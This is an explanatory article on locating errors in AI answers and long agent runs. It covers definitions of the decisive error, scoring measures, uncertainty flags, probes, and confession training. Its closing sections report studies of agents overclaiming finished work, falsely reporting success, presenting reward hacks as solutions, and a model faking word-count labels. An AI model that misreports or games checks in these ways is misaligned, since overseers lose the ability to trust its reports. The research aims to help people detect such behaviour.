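# Error localization: helping human overseers find where an AI system went wrong

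## What is error localization, and why is it a separate burden?

Error localization means finding which part of an AI system's work is wrong. The part may be a sentence in an answer, a line of code, or one action among hundreds. Localizing an error is different from detecting that the work is bad, explaining the error, or correcting it, although people often do all four together without noticing the separate steps.

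Detecting, locating, explaining and correcting an error are separate tasks, and each can be done without the others. Say a baker asks a chatbot to scale a bread recipe from one loaf to three, follows the result, and gets a bowl of batter. The baker has detected an error without rereading the recipe. Locating it means finding the line that calls for 2,100 ml of water. Explaining it means working out that the chatbot multiplied 350 ml by six instead of three. Correcting it means writing 1,050 ml. The baker could also get a correct recipe by asking for a new one, without ever locating the error, or could see that the amount of water is absurd without knowing how the chatbot arrived at it.

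Finding an error in a dozen lines takes a minute, but it is harder in longer work, such as an agent's. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text piece by piece. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal over many rounds. In each round, or step, it usually writes a thought, takes an action and receives the environment's response. The full record of the steps is a run, which many papers call a "trajectory". Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs. Those on coding and computer-use tasks averaged about 30 steps, and the longest reached 200. A reviewer, the human who checks such work, may learn from one failed test that a run went wrong but still have to read the whole record to find where. Reading only the end seldom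 helps, because the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs.

### One run, three places to point

Suppose a client wants to know, in euros, what hotel rooms for 40 conference guests in Zurich will cost. The hotel charges 200 Swiss francs a room. An agent has to work out the sum and email it. This invented run goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan and puts down 14 guests.
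2. It opens the hotel's price list, which gives prices in Swiss francs.
3. It rereads the request and changes 14 to 40.
4. It records the room price as 200 euros.
5. It multiplies and gets 8,000 euros.
6. It drafts an email with that sum.
7. It checks the draft, goes over the arithmetic and finds nothing wrong.
8. It sends the email, which nobody can recall.

Most people would probably blame step 4. Published definitions disagree.

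Rahman and colleagues look for the *first mistake*. They count a step as an error when it is a decision the agent commits to, not just a look at the environment, when it is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and when it takes the task off any path that could still solve it. Step 1 meets the first two conditions, since the request said 40. Read strictly, the third condition excludes every mistake the agent could still repair, so only sending the email would count as an error, and steps 1 and 4 would not. That can't be the intention, because they also count runs in which the agent makes a mistake and then recovers. On a looser reading, a step is an error if the run would fail unless something later offset it, which makes step 1 the first mistake. An annotator could also dismiss the 14 as too minor to count and mark step 4.

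The *decisive error* comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs with labels. Call the run τ, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust what follows. Call the result τ(t). The mistake at step t is decisive if

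Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0,

that is, if correcting it turns failure into success. Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is the target:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }.

(The original formula also records which agent acted, because the paper deals with teams of agents.) The step this picks out in the hotel run depends heavily on the words "adjust what follows".

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return:

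t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after steps 1 to t fails }.

Until the email is sent, the currency mistake could still be caught, so the formula gives step 8. But Chen and colleagues add a rule in words, which blames the missed check when a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and doesn't. Their example is a verifier that lets a made-up fact through two steps after it appeared. In the hotel run, that rule gives step 7, while the formula still gives step 8 because nothing forced the agent to send the email after a poor check.

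These answers suit different purposes. A company would want a human to approve the action at step 8, while a developer would look for the bug at step 4.

### What happens after the repair

Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If we correct step 1 from 14 to 40 and make every later step correct, the email states the right sum. Step 1 is therefore the decisive error, because it is the earliest step whose correction rescues the run, even though the agent had already repaired that slip by itself. More generally, if all later steps are assumed to be correct, correcting the first mistake rescues any run whose task was solvable, so the decisive error is always the first mistake.

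In practice, annotators don't follow the formula that far. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeats the assumption that the rest of the run unfolds correctly, but its annotators separate mistakes the agent later repaired from the one responsible for the failure. This distinction matters because slips like the 14 are the usual case. In 50 failed runs, the annotators found 381 local errors. Of the 331 left after excluding one critical error per run, the agents later repaired 61.9%, and another 6.6% remained but did no harm.

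A different assumption is that the same agent carries on from the corrected step. *ReCast* (2026) cites the Who&When definition but has the system re-execute the run from there. Now the repair at step 1 does very little. The agent opens the same price list and may well misread it again. Suppose it does so 70% of the time. The corrected run then succeeds with probability 0.3, but so does a rerun that keeps the 14, as long as the agent still notices it at step 3. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, build this comparison into their measure. The net gain of a repair is

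R = p(success with the new action) − p(success with the original action),

where the same agent executes the rest in both cases. For step 1 the gain is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. For step 4, suppose that the right currency leads to success 95% of the time and that the check at step 7 catches the wrong one 10% of the time. The gain is 0.85, and step 4 gets the blame that common sense gave it.

Without the subtraction, a step can be blamed by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and re-executing all later steps turns failure into success in at least one of several tries. With three tries at step 1 of the hotel run, the chance that the harmless slip would be blamed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

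Which step was decisive also depends on which agent reruns the task, so an answer is incomplete unless it names the agent. Liao and Liang took failed runs of a small model in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and estimated the value of many single-step repairs by letting different models finish the task. In one run, the same repair, going to the fridge, was the small model's best option at step 0 and a larger model's best option at step 20. When the repair was chosen using the larger model's reruns, the small model's chance of success was 0.25 lower than when it was chosen using the small model's own. The loss was much smaller in two other environments, including one where the choice of repair made little difference in the first place.

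Holding the later steps fixed gives another result. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search for information over several rounds, distinguishes this test from regenerating the later steps. With steps 5 to 8 frozen, correcting the currency at step 4 doesn't change the outcome, because the draft still contains the figure of 8,000 euros. Correcting the draft at step 6 does, so the test locates the error at a symptom. The same definition has now pointed to steps 1, 4 and 6, depending on how the later steps are treated.

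Nobody can try every continuation to find the point of no return, so *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) uses a sample. It runs a number of continuations from the error and the same number from just before it. If at least half of the first set succeed, the error counts as recoverable. If at most a quarter of the first set succeed and at least half of the second set do, it counts as irreversible but avoidable. Any other result counts as ambiguous. On the numbers above, with the hotel agent itself running the continuations, the wrong currency at step 4 would count as ambiguous. Only 10% of the runs that continue from the error succeed, and only about a third of the runs from just before it do, because the agent misreads the price list again 70% of the time.

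Many labels and most simple judges involve no rerun. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the Who&When labels rest on expert judgment. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) list several methods that define the cause by a hypothetical correction but only read the log. Rerunning can also be unreliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical saved copies of 24 mid-run states. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved copies left out the position of the random-number generator. The final grade never changed, and the test used a fixed script in place of a model, so how much this matters for real agents is unknown.

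### Scoring a located error

Suppose the annotators settle on step 4, and a judge, a model used to identify the faulty step in a run, outputs step 5. *Exact match* scores this as wrong, the same as step 8, although a reviewer who goes to step 5 would probably look one line up and see the euros. *Match within k steps* counts any answer at most k steps from the label as correct. *Mean distance* (papers call it mean absolute error) averages the number of steps between answer and label, so a few large errors in long runs can dominate it.

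Tolerance means little in short runs. In the hotel run, an answer of step 4 with a tolerance of three steps counts as correct for any label from step 1 to step 7. Zhang and colleagues therefore left runs of at most ten steps out of their tolerance test. In the longer runs, the best method depended on the tolerance. Showing the judge one step at a time did best with a tolerance of one step, while showing it the whole log did best with a tolerance of two or more.

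Some tools give several hints, each pointing the reviewer to a place that may be wrong. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the hints point to, and *precision* is the share of hints that point to a real error. If annotators marked steps 1 and 4 as errors and a tool highlights steps 2, 4 and 6, recall is one half and precision is one third. Highlighting every step brings recall to 100% but doesn't narrow the reviewer's search, so the two measures should be reported together. Papers often combine them into F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

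F1 scores need careful reading because papers use the name for different measures. Rahman and colleagues use it to measure how well judges detect whether a run failed at all, and conclude that detecting failure is easier than locating it. On software-engineering runs, their best judge reached an F1 of 69.9% for detection, while their best locator reached 27% exact match. But 306 of those 600 runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 68%. This makes the gap poor evidence for their conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), F1 combines the share of sound pieces of reasoning that a method leaves alone with the share of faulty ones where it finds the first wrong step. A method that always answers "no error" gets 100% on the first share, 0% on the second, and 0 overall.

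### What locating costs

For Who&When, three experts in AI agents labelled 184 failures. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, which together is about 27 minutes per failure. They spent part of that time retracing the agents' work. Zhang and colleagues explain that when an agent had searched the web without success, the annotator had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Even so, the experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and settled those by discussion.

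Some of that uncertainty comes from incomplete logs. Chen and colleagues reexamined the 184 failures and judged that a developer could not reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of them, because the logs record each agent's output but not what it had been shown. The question itself adds uncertainty too, because the annotation guideline allows "some subjectivity" and requires one culprit per run even when no agent made an obvious mistake. Rahman and colleagues, who did not force such a choice, found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. Naming one step in these runs is a convention, so a hint that gives a step number is more precise than the facts allow.

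People can agree fairly well on where a run went wrong when the fault is clear. Two annotators in Rahman and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Agreement is harder on longer runs. Qi and colleagues report 0.91 for customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs of about 120. The effort is therefore mostly in the reading, so it is natural to hand the search to a model.

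*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that finding an error is a separate difficulty for models from correcting it. The researchers collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, with the first logical mistake marked in each faulty one. On four of the five tasks, people without special expertise did the marking and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best model of the time, gave the right location, or rightly reported no mistake, in 52.87% of cases. The researchers then tested correction alone by telling a model where its own mistake was, having it write a different step there, and letting it continue. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, this fixed 43.92% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.39% when the location was random. On word sorting,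 it fixed 23.53%, compared with 11.76% for a random location.

Knowing where the error was roughly doubled the repairs on these two tasks. But "can correct" is a generous summary, since on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, say the result is perhaps unsurprising, because continuing from a sound beginning takes the same ability as answering in the first place.

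Their own work revises the other half of the claim. They had eight models write their reasoning one complete thought at a time, told them when the final answer was wrong, and asked for the first faulty thought. The models located their errors more reliably than in ordinary running text, and the advantage grew with model size. Other models, not people, supplied the reference locations. Part of the difficulty in 2023 may therefore have come from the form of the text, but the difficulty remains. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' solutions and let them see the correct solution, so that an inability to solve the problem could not explain a failure. The models still struggled to find the first wrong step.

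Locating an error is also different from explaining it. *MMErroR* (2026) gave models that handle both images and text 200 questions, each with a faulty line of reasoning. Seeing the faulty reasoning barely improved the models' answers. Marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most. The same order may not hold for human reviewers.

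## Can a model tell where it is likely to be wrong?

The cheapest hint would come from the model that writes the answer, while it is writing it. Such a hint, often called a flag, could prompt a reviewer or a search program to check a claim before anyone relies on it. The raw material could be the probabilities the model assigns to words, the variation between its repeated answers, or its internal activity. Developers can also train a model to write the flag itself. (Reports that a model makes after it has answered are a separate method.)

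### Word probabilities and words of doubt

Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible next token. If these are p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more options. A simple flag averages the entropy over each phrase and highlights the phrases with the highest values.

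A model can be sure of a fact but unsure how to word it. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The year should be 1903. "Physicist" is correct but also gets a middling score, because many other words could have followed "Polish".

Asking the model directly is no better. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, whether its own claims were true, it favoured "True" for 93.8% of them, so its answers do little to separate true claims from false ones.

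A model can mark possible errors with hedges such as "I think", which readers already understand. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models use hedges consistently on 11 datasets. It scored the model's confidence in each sentence by how rarely the model's other answers to the same question contradicted it. The average score of the sentences containing a hedge is the confidence that the hedge expresses in that model's usage, which may differ from what people take it to mean. For GPT-5, this average differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on the same task and by 0.26 on other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different hedges also had nearly the same average within a task. Models ranked the hedges in a similar order from task to task, but for most models this was largely because "no hedge"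 counted as one of the options. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reviewer should probably pay attention to whether a sentence has a hedge and ignore which one it is.

### Disagreement between samples

Since the choice of tokens is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. A claim that the model has a firm basis for should recur in most of them, while a guess should vary. The usual procedure is to split the main answer into claims, generate more answers to the same question, and have another model compare each claim with each new answer. The new answer may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it. The doubt score is

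u = contradictions / (supports + contradictions),

which leaves out the silent answers.

Suppose a tourist asks about a bridge. The model replies that it opened in 1932, is 410 metres long and was the work of the engineer Anna Keller. The year is right. The bridge is really 380 metres long, and the engineer was Karl Keller, but many travel sites name Anna. Ten more samples from the model might look like this:

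| Claim | True? | Support | Contradict | Silent | Doubt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932 | Yes | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| 410 metres long | No | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| Engineer was Anna Keller | No | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool highlights only the length, which gives it a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 adds a false alarm on the year and still misses the engineer. A reviewer who started with the most doubtful claim and worked down would reach the engineer last. Sampling measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, and the model may repeat a misconception from its training text every time.

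### Scores from hidden states

Generating and comparing 10 or 20 extra answers for every question is expensive. SpanUQ, the tool that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues built, tries to predict the doubt score from a single answer. It works as follows:

1. As the model processes its answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. SpanUQ averages the hidden states from three layers (layers 22, 24 and 26 of 40 in Qwen3-14B).
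2. A small added network searches the answer with 32 detection slots. Each slot proposes the start and end of a span, a stretch of text that makes one claim, and estimates whether there is a claim there at all. Spans may overlap.
3. For each span, the network combines the hidden states inside it and outputs a probability distribution over doubt scores from 0 to 1. The mean is the estimate.
4. The network takes its own estimates as input for a second pass. The final score is 0.7 times the second estimate plus 0.3 times the first. Slots that probably hold no claim drop out.

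To train the network, the researchers took 20 samples for each of about 20,000 prompts and computed the doubt score above for about 293,000 spans. The trained network adds less than 3% to the time the model needs.

They evaluated it in two ways. One was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen good one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Bad" here means that at least half of the samples that took a position contradicted the claim. The other used people's judgments of whether spans were true. Of all spans, 18.6% were false. After the researchers set aside the fifth with the highest SpanUQ scores, 10.5% of the rest were false. So out of 100 spans with 18.6 errors, 8.4 errors remained and the flags caught 10.2, which is a recall of 55% and a precision of 51%. The same arithmetic gives the right-hand column for the other methods:

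| Method | AUROC against sample disagreement | Recall of human-judged errors when flagging a fifth of spans |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 55% |
| Simpler network, given the correct span boundaries | 0.881 | 45% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 35% |
| Repeated sampling (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.808 | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 29% |
| Probability of "True" when asked | 0.526 | 28% |
| Random flags | 0.5 | 20% |

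Repeated sampling easily beats token entropy in the first column but loses to it in the second, partly because SelfCheckGPT gave every span in an answer the same score here. The first column also favours methods that imitate sampling, as SpanUQ was built to do, so SpanUQ's 0.939 overstates how well it finds false claims. The human judgments are the better guide for a reviewer. By that measure SpanUQ is still clearly the best of these methods, but it misses almost half of the errors, and about half of its flags are on correct text. It also needs a separately trained network for each model and access to the model's hidden states, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

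### A marker the model learns to write

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to write a special "uncertain" marker in its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. The training rewarded each response according to its final answer and whether it contained a marker:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
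| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

(More than two markers incur an extra penalty.) If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 3.5p with a marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without one. A marker therefore raises the expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Under an earlier version of the rewards, a right answer earned 5 without a marker and 1 with one, and a wrong answer earned −1 and 0, so a marker raised the expected reward only when p was below 20%. As one would expect, the model marked fewer of its wrong answers under that version, 61% instead of 76%.

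A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, then determined whether the system looked up evidence. The combined system sent 88.2% of wrong answers (576 of 653) to the lookup, compared with 15.1% before training. The marker can't account for all 576, because by the paper's counts it appeared in only about 499 of the 653 wrong answers.

The model also marked more than a third of its correct answers on the factual test sets. On average, 28.5% of all answers were right, and 10.2% were both right and marked. Another 58.7% were wrong and marked. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the model marked 94.6% of all answers, which hardly narrows the search for errors.

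For error localization, the main weakness is that the reward is the same wherever the marker appears, so training doesn't reward putting it in the right place. The main results also count whole answers, not individual steps. Guo and colleagues show that the first marker can appear early or late in a response, but not that it appears next to the faulty step. So far, there is good evidence for using the marker to flag answers but little for using it to flag steps. The tests also covered only factual questions, not coding or long agent runs.

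The same researchers trained a version that outputs a confidence p after the answer. Its reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, so the model gets the most reward by reporting the true chance. The share of wrong answers with a reported confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, but a single number for the whole answer doesn't show an overseer where to look for the error.

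### What the internal signals measure

A model's activations may contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer again. Gemma got 75.5% right the first time and 79.2% the second. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

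The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on the later request to check the answer. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones Gemma would reject. The best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence and token probabilities, reached 0.715. The activations also seem to play a part in the checking. When the researchers scrambled the answer's representation, Gemma's ability to detect errors almost vanished, and restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of it.

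The figure of 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is true. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would not flag the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma confirmed, which are the ones where a reviewer most needs a hint. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the outward signals, which is no better than guessing. The probe therefore picks up some information that the model doesn't put into words, but that information is weak. The probe's AUROC was much higher, between 0.81 and 0.86, when the wrong answers came from the researchers instead of Gemma.

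A probe trained on whether a model's answers are correct can mostly learn to detect whether the model endorses them. Correct answers are mostly also the ones a model endorses, so a probe that detects either property can look equally good in an ordinary test. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by collecting right answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe trained only on correctness labels should score the right answers higher. In all eight tests where the probe was trained on mathematics and tested on questions about films, or the reverse, it tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874).

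Lu tested simple linear probes on four models of at most 14 billion parameters, using deliberately selected conflict cases, so the result doesn't show how often probes mislead in ordinary use. Still, anyone who offers a correctness probe as a source of hints should report its recall on errors the model endorses, since a good overall score can hide poor recall on them.

### Predicting in advance which situations will go badly

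A reviewer with hundreds of runs to check would also like to know beforehand which kinds of task deserve attention. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can identify these, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Each evaluation consists of many situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each situation is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar had 12 models predict such rates and computed the correlation between prediction and behaviour across situations, where 1 would mean perfect tracking and 0 would mean none.

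| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's own rate, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Choice between two situations: where would you do it more? | 0.22 |
| Model's own rate, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Model's own rate, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same test questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
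| Other models' answers about themselves, same test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Direct self-report had almost no predictive value, partly because of flat denial. In the sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, and a constant prediction scores zero. A forced choice between two situations probably does better because the model can't deny both. But denial doesn't explain the other results in the table. With the exact questions in view, asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). Given a model's behavioural record, another model also predicted its behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). The predictions seem to come from general ideas about how AI assistants behave.

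The evaluation closest to ordinary errors measured which subjects are hard for a model. A model's direct self-reports correlated 0.06 with its results, or 0.43 when it saw the questions. The average scores of other models correlated 0.83 with its results. Little of the pattern was specific to each model, but self-reports didn't reflect the shared part either. On some agent tasks, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports were still poor.

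The one effect of mentioning the model itself was that, on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than those from smaller models, although the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be modestly better. Training four models on their own records improved their self-reports about the behaviour in question, but it also changed that behaviour, so the self-reports partly described how the models behaved before training.

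A developer who wants to know where to look should therefore measure similar models, or ask about AI agents in general. The results don't rule out that a model could flag individual answers, because a doubtful claim leaves traces in the activations that produce it. A rate over many situations, however, may not be present in the activations for any single situation.

### Confident errors and omissions

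The error about the bridge engineer in the earlier example belongs to a well-studied class. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. A standard measure of disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Token probabilities and probes also did worse on self-consistent errors. In two model families, other errors became much rarer as models grew larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent.

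These models were from 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions about the meaning of words, including invented words and common words given new meanings. Disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence each separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.62. On the redefined common words, the AUROC for stated confidence fell to 0.46.

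Confident errors do have a partial remedy, which is to bring in a second model. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe.

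With training and test questions from the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In one test with a much larger second model, the best value of λ was 1, so the first model's activations contributed nothing. The method is then closer to getting a second opinion than to a model detecting its own errors, and it can't help with misconceptions that both models share. The tests used short answers, so they show that a second model can detect a confident error, but not that it can locate one in a long text.

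Omissions are harder to flag because there is no text to highlight. If nine of the ten samples about the bridge mentioned a weight limit and the main answer left it out, the tourist would see no flag, because the method scores only the claims in the main answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied models that write answer keys and other sets of acceptable answers. When the researchers planted errors, models noticed a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. The gap was smaller after subtracting false alarms on correct sets, with detection rates of 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones, but the rate for missing entries was barely distinguishable from zero. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry by reading it, but has to redo the original work to find a missing one.

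Models also did poorly on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether they notice removed text, and fewer removals made the test harder. Placeholders where text had been removed helped substantially, but inserting them requires knowing where text is missing. Letting a model reason before it answers can prevent some omissions. For GPT-5.1, reasoning almost closed the gap between judging entries and listing them when a short rule defined the complete set, such as all words on a list with a double letter, but no such rule defines what a medical summary or legal brief should include.

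## Will a model report afterwards where it failed?

After finishing a task, a model can review all of its work and report what went wrong. The report could include omissions, which a highlight can't mark. Agents already end most tasks with a summary for the user, so a reviewer might hope to find the faults listed there.

Models often don't report where they failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had to review sets of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models falsely reported success in 22.8% of their responses after a failure. For three of the models, the rate was 85% in scenarios with a forced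 choice and close to zero in neutral ones.

Ignorance explains only some unreported failures. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated, and found that the agent knew what it was doing in 97% of them. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs with reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported similar behaviour during training at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so.

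In such cases the model has the information a reviewer needs but leaves it out of its summary. One remedy is to ask the model for a separate report and reward that report only for honesty.

### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this method. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Confessions add a second output with a reward of its own:

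1. The model answers the user and earns a reward for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, an instruction that comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model writes the report in three parts. It lists all the explicit and implicit objectives the answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
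4. A separate judge model scores the report for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of the uncertainties.
5. This score affects only the report. It never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

In confession training, a model that cheats and then confesses keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for confessing. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer was good, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks, not just special honesty tests.

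The answer and the confession are rewarded separately, but *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training still changes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produce the answers, so it could in theory make the answers worse. It proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter instead, a small add-on that stays switched off while the main model works. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in shared weights, because the confessing model can draw on its internal activity from when it answered, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet measured how much this helps.

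In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of the real length. In the published English translation, the third sentence is labeled 12 but has 20 words. A judge that is bad at counting might accept such labels.

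In its confession, the model marked the description of the sport as fully compliant and the alternating lengths as not compliant. It added that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words. This tells a reviewer which requirement to check and which sentence to start with, which is helpful for a short letter. But the confession mainly identifies the broken requirement rather than the location of the error. In a run of 200 steps, a reviewer who learned only that "state the total in euros" was not met would still have most of the searching to do. OpenAI's tests measured whether the model confessed to a failure, not whether it pointed to the right passage or step.

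### Why honesty should pay, and when it might not

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might be expected to fool the judge of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues explain with a coding task why it might not. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing a program that really passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking them. Tricking them earns more, so that is what training teaches. The choice in the confession is different. A denial may again fool the judge half of the time. An honest admission is easy to write, because the model can show how it tricked the tests. It is also easy to check, because the judge has to verify one specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts an admission with probability q and a denial with probability d, honesty earns more when

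q > d.

With d = 0.5, any q above 0.5 is enough. The judge can accept false reports often, as long as it accepts honest ones more often. The incentive to cheat in the answer remains, since 50% is still higher than 10%, so confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

The argument is weaker for faults that the judge would never find by itself. Barak and colleagues contrast the truth with an elaborate lie, but a model can hide a fault simply by marking the objective as met. If the judge misses a subtle bug 95% of the time, an admission has to convince the judge more than 95% of the time. It might do so if the model can supply an input that crashes the program, but probably not if the fault is a strained reading of a historical document, since the judge may doubt the admission as much as the denial.

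Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this kind of comparison in training, although not with confessions. They asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which earned a reward r if a checker confirmed it. It could also answer "correct", which always earned b because the reward system didn't check it. On a buggy function, the honest answer therefore earned p × r on average, where p is the model's rate of finding a valid input, and the bluff earned b. The simple prediction is that honesty survives when

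p × r / b > 1.

Across seven setups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with honesty collapsed, but most runs well below it did. In one of the puzzle setups, a probe on the collapsed models' activations could still separate true cases from false ones, so the models still represented the distinction they had stopped reporting.

The experiments also show that the simple comparison can mislead. The model learns to answer "correct" from functions that really are correct, and early in training it extends this habit to buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty on code first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. In the confession example, that ratio would mean that an admission convinces the judge 62.5% of the time and a denial 50%. A small advantage for honesty may therefore take a long time to have an effect.

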